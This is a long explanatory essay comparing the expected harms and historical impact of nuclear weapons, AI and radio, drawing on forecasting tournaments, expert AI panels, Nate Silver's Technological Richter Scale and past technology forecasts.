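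Forecasters stopped updating their numbers a month before ChatGPT came out, and some of their shorter-term predictions can now be checked. Of the 172 questions, the organisers examined 38 whose answers are now known in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and specialists had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

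Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters could not beat a simple forecast of no change. Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to views about long-term risk. The organisers therefore can't say whose estimates of extinction risk deserve more trust.

The errors about AI still suggest that the superforecasters' risk figures from 2022 are now too low by their own reasoning. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Their median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. (The first figure is lower than the 0.38% in the table because only some of them answered the survey.)

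### Later forecasts

In a later, larger survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public said 10%.

Earlier surveys covered different periods, so they are easier to compare as yearly risks. If the chance of an event over n years is p, the yearly chance is

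1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

In 2005, 79 security specialists gave a median of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years, or about 2.2% a year. The 5% estimate from 2024 works out at roughly 0.26% a year, and the specialists' forecasts in the tournament at about 0.11%. The lower figures don't show that experts became less worried, because the events differ. A nuclear attack might kill a few thousand people, while the other two surveys covered events that kill at least 10 million and at least 800 million. No attack occurred between 2005 and 2015, which is consistent with the 2005 forecast's 80% chance of no attack.

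Williams and colleagues also asked about six policies, including a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear states. The median expert thought all six together would halve the risk. Unlike the force of a warhead, a technology's expected harm therefore depends partly on how governments manage it.

The disagreement about AI risk has proved hard to reduce. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about it. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

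The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a panel it questioned in May and June 2026. The experts' median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress meant AI that is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress meant AI that matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. If progress is rapid, the panel put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI.

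The gap between 2% and 10% is almost as wide as the 2022 gap between superforecasters and AI specialists, so some of that earlier disagreement may have been about how fast AI would improve. The panel answered before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which make slow progress less plausible.

### Toby Ord and the AI researchers

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 0.1% chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and a 10% chance that AI would. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and, for example, a permanent collapse of civilisation. His total for all causes was about one in six. Ord therefore put the AI risk at a hundred times the nuclear risk, while the tournament's groups put it at five to seven times.

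In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They asked what would follow if machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate of the chance of extremely bad results, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Most researchers still thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one.

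When asked about AI causing extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, 47% of respondents put the chance above 10%. In another group, asked only about such disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, 51% did. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the difference probably came from chance or wording.

Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, 36% of whom agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. These researchers agreed only that such a catastrophe is possible, so the survey result cannot be used as a probability in the formula.

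Studies also define "catastrophe" differently. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk. A catastrophe there meant any event with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The tournament's death threshold is about 800 times as high.

### A calculation for both technologies

The tournament is the best source for comparing nuclear weapons with AI, because it used the same definitions and time limit for both. Its catastrophes would kill at least 800 million of the world's 8 billion people. Assume that one short of extinction kills 2 billion, roughly Xia's figure for a severe war between India and Pakistan, and that extinction kills all 8 billion. Extinction also counts as a catastrophe, so its probability has to come off the first term to avoid counting the same deaths twice.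 The superforecasters' medians then give, for nuclear weapons,

(4% − 0.074%) × 2 billion + 0.074% × 8 billion = 84 million deaths

and for AI,

(2.13% − 0.38%) × 2 billion + 0.38% × 8 billion = 65 million deaths

Nuclear weapons rank above AI when only people already alive are counted. Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, roughly 100 billion people if births continued at about 130 million a year for another 800 years. If they are included in the loss from extinction, AI ranks above nuclear weapons.

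| Expected loss by 2100 | Nuclear, superforecasters | AI, superforecasters | Nuclear, specialists | AI, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 84 million | 65 million | 193 million | 420 million |
| Deaths and 100 billion future people | 158 million | 445 million | 743 million | 3.4 billion |

By superforecasters' estimates, AI is slightly less harmful than nuclear weapons in the upper row and almost three times as harmful in the lower row, which includes people who are never born. By specialists' estimates, AI is more harmful in both rows. Philosophers disagree about whether people who are never born count as a loss, and only the upper row is relevant to those who think they don't.

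The order in the upper row could also change. If the smaller catastrophes killed fewer than about 1.1 billion people instead of 2 billion, AI would rank above nuclear war on the superforecasters' numbers too. This is one reason the argument about soot matters for the comparison.

### Why radio scores close to nothing

Nobody has asked forecasters for the chance that radio will kill a tenth of humanity, because it could not plausibly do so. The harms that researchers have linked to radio are real but much smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about a tenth of participation in the Rwandan genocide to the radio station RTLM. If deaths were proportional to participation, the station caused about 50,000 of at least 500,000 deaths. Even if radio caused that many deaths every year until 2100, the total would be under 4 million, less than a twentieth of the superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons.

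Radio's political effects could have been much larger than its direct ones. If, for illustration, there is a 1% chance that radio tipped Germany towards Hitler, and so towards a war that killed 50 million people, that would add 500,000 expected deaths, ten times the Rwandan figure. But the 1% is made up, and we can't estimate the real probability from the studies of German radio.

Expected harm therefore gives radio a very low score. The method gives most weight to rare, enormous losses, which makes it useful for nuclear weapons and AI, but it doesn't count the small changes radio made to hundreds of millions of lives, mostly without killing anyone.

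### What is wrong with the method

For AI, the formula makes opinions look like measurements, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes and engineers have no agreed model of how one would unfold. The forecasters were not a random sample, because about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The nuclear figures also involve judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute lists earlier estimates of existential risk from nuclear war that range from 0.005% to 1.58%, though the definitions vary.

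People are especially poor at estimating very small probabilities. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about the risk of extinction, those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%, while those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but nobody has shown by how much.

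These small numbers matter because they dominate the sum. In the lower row of the table, extinction accounts for 92% of the superforecasters' total for AI, although they gave it only a 0.38% chance. Counting 10 trillion future people instead of 100 billion would make extinction almost the entire total, and the choice depends on how long one thinks humanity might last. Common harms add little to the sum even when they are likely. The 2026 panel's median expert thought there was a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. An accident that is certain to kill 50 people adds 50 to the sum, while a 1% chance of killing 2 billion adds 20 million.

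Expected harm also leaves out benefits, which for AI may be about as large as the harm. The same panel forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the experts' median forecast for 2050 is 1.65 million deaths if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, or 1.15 million fewer deaths that year.

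The panel also estimated that the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 8 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. If such a catastrophe killed between 800 million and 2 billion people, the extra risk would mean 64 to 160 million expected deaths by 2100, or 0.9 to 2.2 million a year. The medical gain from three diseases alone is in the same range. This comparison is rough because it omits all other medical benefits and the possibility of extinction, but judging whether faster AI would be good or bad on balance requires counting the benefits as well as the harms.

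Nuclear weapons may also have saved lives by preventing war during the long peace. At Clauset's rate for very large wars, they would have saved at most about 18 million lives over 81 years, less than a quarter of the 84 million expected deaths. The lives saved could exceed the expected deaths if a third world war was much likelier than that rate implies, or would have killed far more than 50 million people.

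Despite these faults, leaving out possible future harm would be worse. A count of recorded deaths alone would consist mainly of the more than 100,000 people killed in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That is about twice the toll implied for one Rwandan radio station, and road accidents kill as many people worldwide in a month or two. Even if the superforecasters overestimated the nuclear risk a hundredfold, the expected toll by 2100 would be about 840,000, several times the number killed in the two cities.

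The same argument is weaker for AI because, unlike the nuclear risk, the risk from misaligned AI could still turn out to be zero, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

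## Expert rankings and the Technological Richter Scale

Expected harm leaves out a technology's benefits. Some researchers and journalists have instead asked well-informed people how much a technology has changed or will change the world, counting all its effects. Silver's Technological Richter Scale gives respondents a common set of levels for their answers.

### The two rules

Silver set out the scale in his book *On the Edge* (2024), in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length. Silver named it after the earthquake scale that the physicist Charles Richter devised in 1935, and borrowed two of its rules. Each level has ten times the impact of the one below, and inventions become about ten times rarer with each level.

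The lowest level is a half-formed thought in the shower. At level 3 somebody patents the idea or builds a prototype, and at level 5 it is an important product in its category, such as the leading brand of windshield wipers. The table gives Silver's examples for the upper levels and the examples shown to a panel of AI experts who later used the scale.

| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples | The panel's examples |
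|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Disrupts its own field, with some effects beyond it | Post-it notes, the video cassette recorder (VCR) | VCR |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade that changes daily life | Credit cards, social media | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Changes the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
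| 10 | Begins a new epoch for the planet | AI taking control from humans, or another "technological singularity" | The rise of humans |

Silver also uses decimals. He puts Post-it notes at 6.0 and the VCR at 6.8 or 6.9, which makes the VCR six to eight times as important, although both are in category 6.

If both rules held exactly, every level would add up to the same total. Ten inventions at level 9 would have the same combined impact as a hundred at level 8 or ten thousand at level 6. All the office products and kitchen gadgets in history would matter as much as fire, the wheel and the printing press put together, which is hard to believe. The second rule does not fit the dates very well either. Electricity, the car and the internet all spread within about 120 years, although each is supposed to be a candidate for technology of the century. Invention may have sped up, or people may overrate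 the inventions they grew up with.

### Nuclear weapons at 9, radio near 8

Silver ranks nuclear weapons by what they could do, and the first rule makes it possible to check his ranking. Let the impact of a level 8 technology be one unit. Level 9 is then 10 units and level 10 is 100. A 10% chance of a level 10 event has an expected impact of

0.10 × 100 = 10 units

which is level 9. Leaving aside what the weapons have already done, Silver's ranking therefore implies about a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would count as a 10.

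The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, which is worth 4 units, or about level 8.6. The nuclear specialists' 8% gives about level 8.9. Both are close to Silver's 9, but both depend on counting the death of a tenth of humanity as a level 10 event. If only extinction counts, the superforecasters' 0.074% estimate puts nuclear weapons at about 6.9, near the VCR. That is absurdly low, so anyone who uses the scale has to count smaller catastrophes, the weapons' influence on politics since 1945, or both.

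Radio is harder to place. Broadcasting brought entertainment into the home, as the VCR did, but it also changed news and elections, so it belongs at least with social media in the high sevens. Zvi thinks 7 is reasonable for mobile phones and that they could be an 8. Mobile phones are only one use of radio waves, and including broadcasting, radar, satellite navigation and Wi-Fi probably takes radio in the broad sense to a low 8. To be an 8 by Silver's second rule, it would also have to be a candidate for technology of the century. Radio would be on most people's list for the twentieth century, but so would aircraft, antibiotics and the computer, and few people would put radio first.

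A reasonable range for radio is therefore 7.5 to 8.5, where the top represents ten times the impact of the bottom. Some of the uncertainty arises because many people now reach the internet by radio, and the scale has no rule for dividing the impact between radio and the internet.

### Disputes over Silver's examples

Zvi finds the scale useful but disagrees with several of Silver's rankings. Silver puts the blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies, in the sevens and the microwave oven at 6. Zvi ran online polls that compared the blockchain with various technologies in the sixes, and it lost so badly that he moved it down to a low 6 at best. The microwave lost just as badly to technologies in the sevens. He also thinks Silver underrates credit cards, at least if debit cards are included.

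Pairwise polls are a sensible way to rank inventions, since people find it easier to choose between two than to score each one. But they don't measure how far apart the inventions are in importance. In the polls, electricity clearly beat both the internet and the car, which Silver puts on the same level, but the votes don't show whether electricity was twice or nine times as important.

Zvi also tried using money. The AI model Claude estimated that the time microwaves have saved is worth $4.5 trillion, and the market value of all cryptocurrencies was about $2 trillion. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first adds up past benefits and the second is what buyers pay today in the hope of future gains. Even if they were, the first is only a little more than twice the second, not ten times. Zvi thinks the microwave's true value is several times higher, but the example shows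 how much work it would take to rank even a simple pair of inventions properly.

### Whether AI can stop at 9

The more important dispute is about AI. In 2024, the best models were at the level of GPT-4. Zvi argued then that if progress stopped at about GPT-5's level, AI would still be "only internet big", at 8.0 to 8.5, once people had made it cheaper and built it into their work. Only 45% of respondents to one of his polls agreed that GPT-5-level models would be enough for that.

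He thinks any substantial progress beyond GPT-5 takes AI into the nines, and that AI cannot stay there. AI that changed history as much as agriculture did would probably be smarter than people, or able to help build something that was. That would be at least a 10, because humans might no longer control the future. He suggests it could even be an 11, since it would affect more than one planet.

OpenAI and its competitors have since released models well beyond GPT-5, so by this argument an 8 is no longer possible. But the argument infers AI's impact from its capabilities, and the scale measures only impact. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor in effect make AI an 8 by comparing it with electricity and the internet. Agriculture and the printing press became 9s over centuries, as people adopted them, although neither invented its successor.

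AI differs from nuclear weapons and radio because it can help to build better AI. If that process works well, AI would probably not stay at 9 on the scale for long. If hospitals, factories and laws slow everything down, it could stay there for decades. Silver is less certain than Zvi. In *It's time to come to grips with AI* (January 2025), he judged that AI would be at least a high 7 or low 8 even if it improved only modestly.

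### The panel's forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe in 2026, consists of several hundred computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists who answer monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers chose the members and what they said in the first surveys. In the summer of 2025 the organisers asked the panel how likely AI was to reach each level of Silver's scale by the end of 2040. They also asked superforecasters and members of the public, and repeated the question in April and May 2026.

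The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer forecasts. On average, experts put the chance of level 8 at 35%, level 9 at 24% and level 10 at 11%. Superforecasters gave similar figures of 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Members of the public expected considerably less impact.

Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose level 7, technology of the decade, as the most likely outcome, but by 2026 they most often chose level 8.

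These differences look small because the scale is logarithmic. The 2026 gap of 0.81 of a level between experts and the public corresponds to a difference in impact of about 6.5 times, and the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 corresponds to about 2.5 times.

Many individual forecasts also changed in ways the averages don't show. Over nine months, about a quarter of the repeat respondents changed their forecast by more than one level, with 15% moving up and 11% moving down. Some had probably learned something new about AI, but since nearly as many moved down as up, others may have read the question differently the second time.

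In their written reasons in 2025, panelists disagreed about AI's current impact as well as its future impact. Many who gave high forecasts thought AI was already past level 6, and some put it at 7 or even 8 because it was affecting schools, energy planning and relations between states. Many who gave low forecasts rated it a 5 or a 6 and saw it as an extension of the internet or a better search engine.

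They also disagreed about bottlenecks. One expert said that if ships and ports became far more efficient, a blockage in the Suez or Panama Canal would cost much more, because more trade would depend on the canal. Similarly, AI could speed up most of an economy while slow parts, such as energy supply or building permits, still held it back. Another panelist pointed out that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics and the computer about 25 years to have its effect. Those who expected more from AI replied that people were adopting it much faster than any earlier technology.

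The panel does not seem to share Zvi's view that a 9 leads straight to a 10, since it gave level 9 twice the probability of level 10. Its other answers point the same way. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job better than a top-tenth professional, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and, if it came, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Multiplying the two gives

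0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

but the experts put the chance of AI reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040 at 35%. So they must think that AI could match agriculture or the wheel without AGI. The comparison is rough, because the 20% comes from medians and the 35% from averages.

### What the mean level hides

The mean of 8.06 suggests that experts expect AI to be about as important as electricity. Their expected impact is much larger. In units of level 8, it is

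0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 = 0.35 + 2.4 + 11 = 13.75 units

The remaining 30% of the probability is on level 7 and below, and adds at most 0.03 to the total. The 11% chance of level 10 therefore accounts for about four fifths of the total, while level 8, the most likely outcome, accounts for less than 3%.

The mean level doesn't show this because it averages the logarithms of impact. If a technology has an even chance of being an 8 or a 10, its mean level is 9, which corresponds to 10 units. But its expected impact is about 50 units, halfway between 1 and 100. The panel's mean of 8.06 corresponds to about 1.15 units, a twelfth of the panel's expected impact.

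AI's expected impact of 13.8 units is equivalent to level 9.1. Silver ranked nuclear weapons by expected value, and by that rule AI belongs on the same level as they do. Judged by its most likely outcome, AI is an 8, like electricity. Silver's 9 for the bomb and the panel's 8.06 for AI are not directly comparable, because only Silver's number is based on expected impact.

Small changes in the probabilities of the top levels have a large effect on the total. Moving one percentage point from level 9 to level 10 adds 0.9 units, ten times as much as moving ten points from level 7 to level 8. The 11% is also an average, which a few people can raise. If one expert in ten gave level 10 an 80% chance and the rest gave it just over 3%, the average would still be 11%, and most of AI's expected impact would come from those few experts' opinions.

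The factor of ten is also a weak point. Each step on Richter's scale means about ten times more ground motion and about 32 times more energy, but Silver describes it as a scale of energy on which each step is ten times more powerful. The panel's organisers told respondents only that the Technological Richter Scale was "roughly logarithmic", so nobody knows what factor the respondents had in mind. The table repeats the calculation with other factors.

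| Impact of each level compared with the one below | Expected impact of AI (level 8 = 1) | Share from level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | About 2 | Just under half |
| 10 times | 13.8 | About 80% |
| 32 times | About 121 | 93% |

If each level on the scale represents three times the impact of the level below, AI's expected impact is about twice that of electricity. If each level represents 32 times the impact, AI's expected impact is more than a hundred times greater than electricity's, based on the same panel answers. Level 10 matters more than any other single level in all three versions, but the size of the total depends on the multiplier used.

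### The Atlantic's ranking

An older ranking avoids the problem of steps because it only puts inventions in order. In 2013 *The Atlantic* asked twelve scientists, historians and technologists which innovations since the wheel had done most to shape modern life. Each panelist chose 25 innovations and ranked them, and the editors combined the lists. In *The 50 Greatest Breakthroughs Since the Wheel*, Fallows (2013) considers the question worth asking because it has no right answer.

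The printing press ranked first, followed by electricity, penicillin, semiconductor electronics and optical lenses. Nuclear fission ranked 21st and radio 28th. The fission entry covers power stations as well as the bomb, so nuclear weapons alone might have ranked lower. The telephone and the telegraph were both just above radio, and television was far below it at 45th.

The Atlantic's panelists ranked Silver's three main examples of level 8 ahead of fission, with electricity at No. 2, the internet at No. 9 and the car at No. 18. Silver would put nuclear weapons above all three. The two rankings agree about the printing press, so they probably differ on nuclear weapons because the panelists considered what had shaped modern life, whereas Silver counted what the weapons might still do.

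The seven-place gap between fission and radio means little, because one or two panelists with different tastes could have reversed their order. The twelve panelists made 25 choices each, so the fifty winners averaged at most six nominations. Fallows reports that even the printing press was on only ten of the twelve lists.

Shared credit is a problem here too. The note on electricity credits it with seven other entries, including radio, the internet and the personal computer. If radio's benefits are counted under electricity, radio should rank much lower, and if they are counted under radio, electricity should lose some of its lead. The Atlantic acknowledges that the atomic bomb and the plough cannot be compared fairly, though both are on its list.

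AI is not on the list. The ranking covered only past innovations, and by 2013 AI had done little that a panel would have called a breakthrough in modern life. According to Northwestern University's *The 50 Greatest Breakthroughs Since the Wheel* (2013), Joel Mokyr, one of the twelve panelists, rejected the view of some economists that innovation was slowing down.

### Good and bad in one number

A technology can score a 9 because it feeds the world or because it might destroy it. In a January 2025 article, Silver separates these questions with a grid: one axis is whether AI will be among the most important technologies ever, and the other is whether its impact will be good or bad. In his book, he also estimates how likely AI's effects are to be good at each level of the scale. At level 10, he gives even odds of a very good or a very bad result. Zvi agrees that a 10 would be one or the other,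 but thinks the odds of a good result are worse than even.

Silver has since become more worried about AI's possible harms. On November 24, he called it "insane" that AI companies are racing towards superintelligence without a confident plan to control it (Silver, 2026). His rating of AI on the scale could still stay the same, because a disaster and a triumph of the same size get the same number.

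Another difficulty is that the panel's organisers asked for the "net impact" of AI, which panelists could reasonably interpret in two ways. Suppose AI brings benefits worth 60 units and does harm worth 50. A panelist who subtracts the harm gets 10 units, which is level 9, while one who adds it gets 110 units, slightly more than level 10.

The same survey had separate questions about whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 57.5% expected a positive effect, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. Superforecasters expected slightly less change than experts but were more optimistic about it. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked the panel about AI's harms and benefits in separate surveys, which is a better way to get comparable answers.

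### What the examples do to the answers

Because there is no unit of impact, respondents have only the examples to go by. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects and anchoring among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Anchoring happens when a number or example people have just seen pulls their answer towards it.

The panel's examples differ from Silver's in ways that could affect the ratings. The organisers left out nuclear weapons, so respondents compared AI with agriculture and the wheel and saw no example of a technology that ranks high because it is dangerous. The organisers also added the Industrial Revolution to a level where Silver lists single inventions. The Industrial Revolution was a cluster of technologies, as AI is, so a 9 is easier to imagine for AI than for radio.

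Level 10 changed most. Silver's main example is AI taking control from humans, while the panel's is the rise of humans, which was not a technology. Silver had said that the present epoch began when humans became the dominant species, not when they first appeared. A panelist who expected AI to end disease and poverty under human control might well have chosen level 10, so the 11% is not an estimate of the chance that AI takes over.

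The scale's levels could be defined better. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk with detailed guidance on what each severity rating meant. Benefits and political change would be harder to define this way, but a scale of impact could at least state how many people a level 8 technology affects and how much it changes their lives.

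The panel's organisers decided never to score the answers, because the question is subjective. They reward panelists for accuracy on most other questions, but here they offered only $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations. Nobody will be able to say in 2041 who was right about level 9, although some of the panel's forecasts about what AI can do have already been tested.

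## How well people have forecast which technologies would matter

Enough time has passed to check the early forecasts about radio and nuclear energy. Some of the least accurate came from leading experts in the technology, and one of the most accurate came from a novelist.

### What people expected of radio

Guglielmo Marconi wanted to send telegrams to places that wires could not reach. His customers were shipping companies, navies and newspapers, and each message was meant for one recipient. Anyone in range could listen in, which looked like a defect, and his engineers worked for years on tuning to reduce it.

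He also predicted, in *Technical World Magazine* in 1912, that the wireless era would make war impossible, "because it will make war ridiculous". The First World War began two years later, and both sides used wireless to direct their ships, aircraft and guns.

Maclaurin's *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry* dates Marconi's first two-mile message to 1896 and the first regular broadcasts to 1920. In 1907 Lee De Forest applied for a patent on the triode, a valve that could amplify weak signals. In 1915 AT&T sent speech from Virginia to the Eiffel Tower. Engineers could therefore have broadcast concerts some years before anyone built a business on broadcasting.

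David Sarnoff, who worked for Marconi's American company, proposed a "radio music box" that would bring concerts, lectures and baseball scores into the home. Historians dispute whether he wrote this in 1915 or 1916. In 1920 he forecast sales of $75 million over three years, and RCA, which had taken over the company, sold about $83 million worth of sets from 1922 to 1924. Sarnoff predicted the market very well, but his forecast did not mention propaganda, the use of radio that mattered most in Germany ten years later.

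### What people expected of nuclear energy

H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, about a war in 1956. *Strange even to the men who used them* (Wellerstein, 2026) traces the science to popular lectures by the chemist Frederick Soddy, published in 1909. Soddy said a bottle with about 14 ounces of uranium held as much energy as 900 tons of coal. Splitting every uranium atom in the bottle would release about as much as 1,100 tons, though nobody in 1909 knew atoms could split. Soddy imagined the energy lighting London, and Wellerstein thinks Wells himself came up with the idea of using it as a weapon.

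Wells's bombs burn for weeks instead of exploding at once. An airman bites off a stud to let in air, then throws the bomb over the side by hand. The invented element inside gives out half its remaining energy every 17 days and leaves the battlefields radioactive. Wells correctly predicted the use of aircraft, the ruined cities and the contamination three decades early. In the novel, the destruction also frightens the surviving governments into forming a world state, which did not happen.

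Physicists were more doubtful about atomic energy. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", according to *The Times*. Some newspapers reported that he meant only the methods then available, and if so, he was right. When experimenters fired protons at atoms, so few hit a nucleus that the apparatus used far more energy than the reactions released.

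Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London who had read Wells's novel, saw the report and set out to find an exception. If an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, each of those could strike another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself. He did not know which element would do this. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British navy to keep it secret. In December 1938, a little over five years after Rutherford's speech, chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits.

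Once reactors were possible, officials overestimated what they would do. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power now supplies a little under a tenth of the world's electricity, and customers still pay for it by the kilowatt-hour. Most of its cost comes from building the station, so even free uranium would not make it too cheap to meter.

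### Why the forecasts went wrong

In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg notes the high failure rate of firms that try to innovate, but he was more interested in inventions that succeeded and still surprised people. They were surprising partly because new technologies start out primitive. Leading scientists and businesspeople failed to foresee the later uses and markets of the telephone, the transistor, the digital computer and the gas turbine, four examples that the Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* takes from his account. When Bell Laboratories announced the transistor in 1948, *The New York Times* put the news in its column on radio programmes.

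Many inventions need other inventions before they are useful. The laser became important to telephone companies only when engineers had made glass fibres clear enough to carry its light over long distances. Bell's patent lawyers at first saw no reason to patent the laser, because light had never mattered to the telephone business. Broadcasting similarly depended on the triode, which Marconi could not have counted on in 1896.

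Rosenberg told the Stanford University News Service that Marconi knew how wireless worked, but that seeing how it might enlarge human experience took imagination, a different skill. Rosenberg suggested defining a major innovation as one that gives later inventors a framework for many small improvements. By that definition, nobody can know an invention's full impact at the start, because it depends on improvements not yet made.

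Rosenberg's explanation fits radio better than the bomb, whose main use was obvious as soon as physicists knew that uranium could split. The uncertain part was political, since no one in the 1930s could have worked out from physics journals that a war would lead the United States to pay for a bomb. Politics influenced radio too. Listeners in the United States, Britain and Germany had similar sets but heard very different programs, because American stations relied on advertising, Britain gave a monopoly to a public broadcaster, and Germany's stations were under state control when Hitler took office.

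### Hit rates over decades

Famous quotations are a biased sample of forecasts because people remember the most embarrassing ones. It is fairer to check every forecast on an old list. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright's 2002 paper *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* reported that a panel of judges rated fewer than half of these forecasts as both good and timely.

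About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. The list included two-way pocket telephones, which use radio and which billions of people now carry. It also included artificial moons to light large areas at night, and mining with nuclear explosives.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar difference in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018). They asked experts to rate the accuracy of forecasts that military writers had made in the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, but they did better on technologies that collect and process information than on those that have physical effects, such as moving vehicles or destroying targets. Physical machines usually take longer to improve and are more expensive to test, and forecasters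 tend to underestimate both the time and the expense.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research checked several hundred predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. A little under half of those clear enough to judge had come true. That is respectable for predictions that often looked decades ahead, but it is hard to know what to compare it with.

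Luke Muehlhauser argued in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that old forecasts are often too vague to judge, and that few state a probability. There is usually no simple method to compare them with, such as assuming that nothing will change, so it is hard to tell how difficult the questions were. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time by predicting only safe things may be far less useful than one who is right about revolutions 20% of the time. He concluded that researchers could learn little from the historical record about how far to trust forecasts that look ten or more years ahead.

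### A forecast about mathematics

Recent forecasts about AI avoid several of these faults because they come with probabilities, definitions and deadlines. In 2025, the expert panel that rated AI on Silver's scale also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven mathematical problems in 2000, with a prize of $1 million for each, and only one had been solved by 2025. The panel's median forecast was 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%, according to Murphy and colleagues.

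The event happened about a year later, on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Quanta Magazine reports in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether they allow some tiny part of a fluid to reach infinite speed. After working for 88 hours, about 10,000 AI agents found a case in which this happens, and another model then wrote the proof in Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November.

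Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened. For the median expert it is

(1 − 0.60)² = 0.16

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The most confident quarter of the panel scored less than 0.04, and the most doubtful quarter scored more than 0.49.

This score makes the panel look better than it was, because it ignores how early the event came. If the chance was the same every year, 60% over 15 years comes to only about 6% a year. On the same assumption, even an expert who gave 81% was giving the first year only about a 10% chance. Most experts probably thought the later years more likely than the earlier ones, so their chances for the first year may have been lower still. One event cannot show that the panel is badly calibrated, but the forecasters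 in the 2022 tournament had made the same mistake about AI and mathematics.

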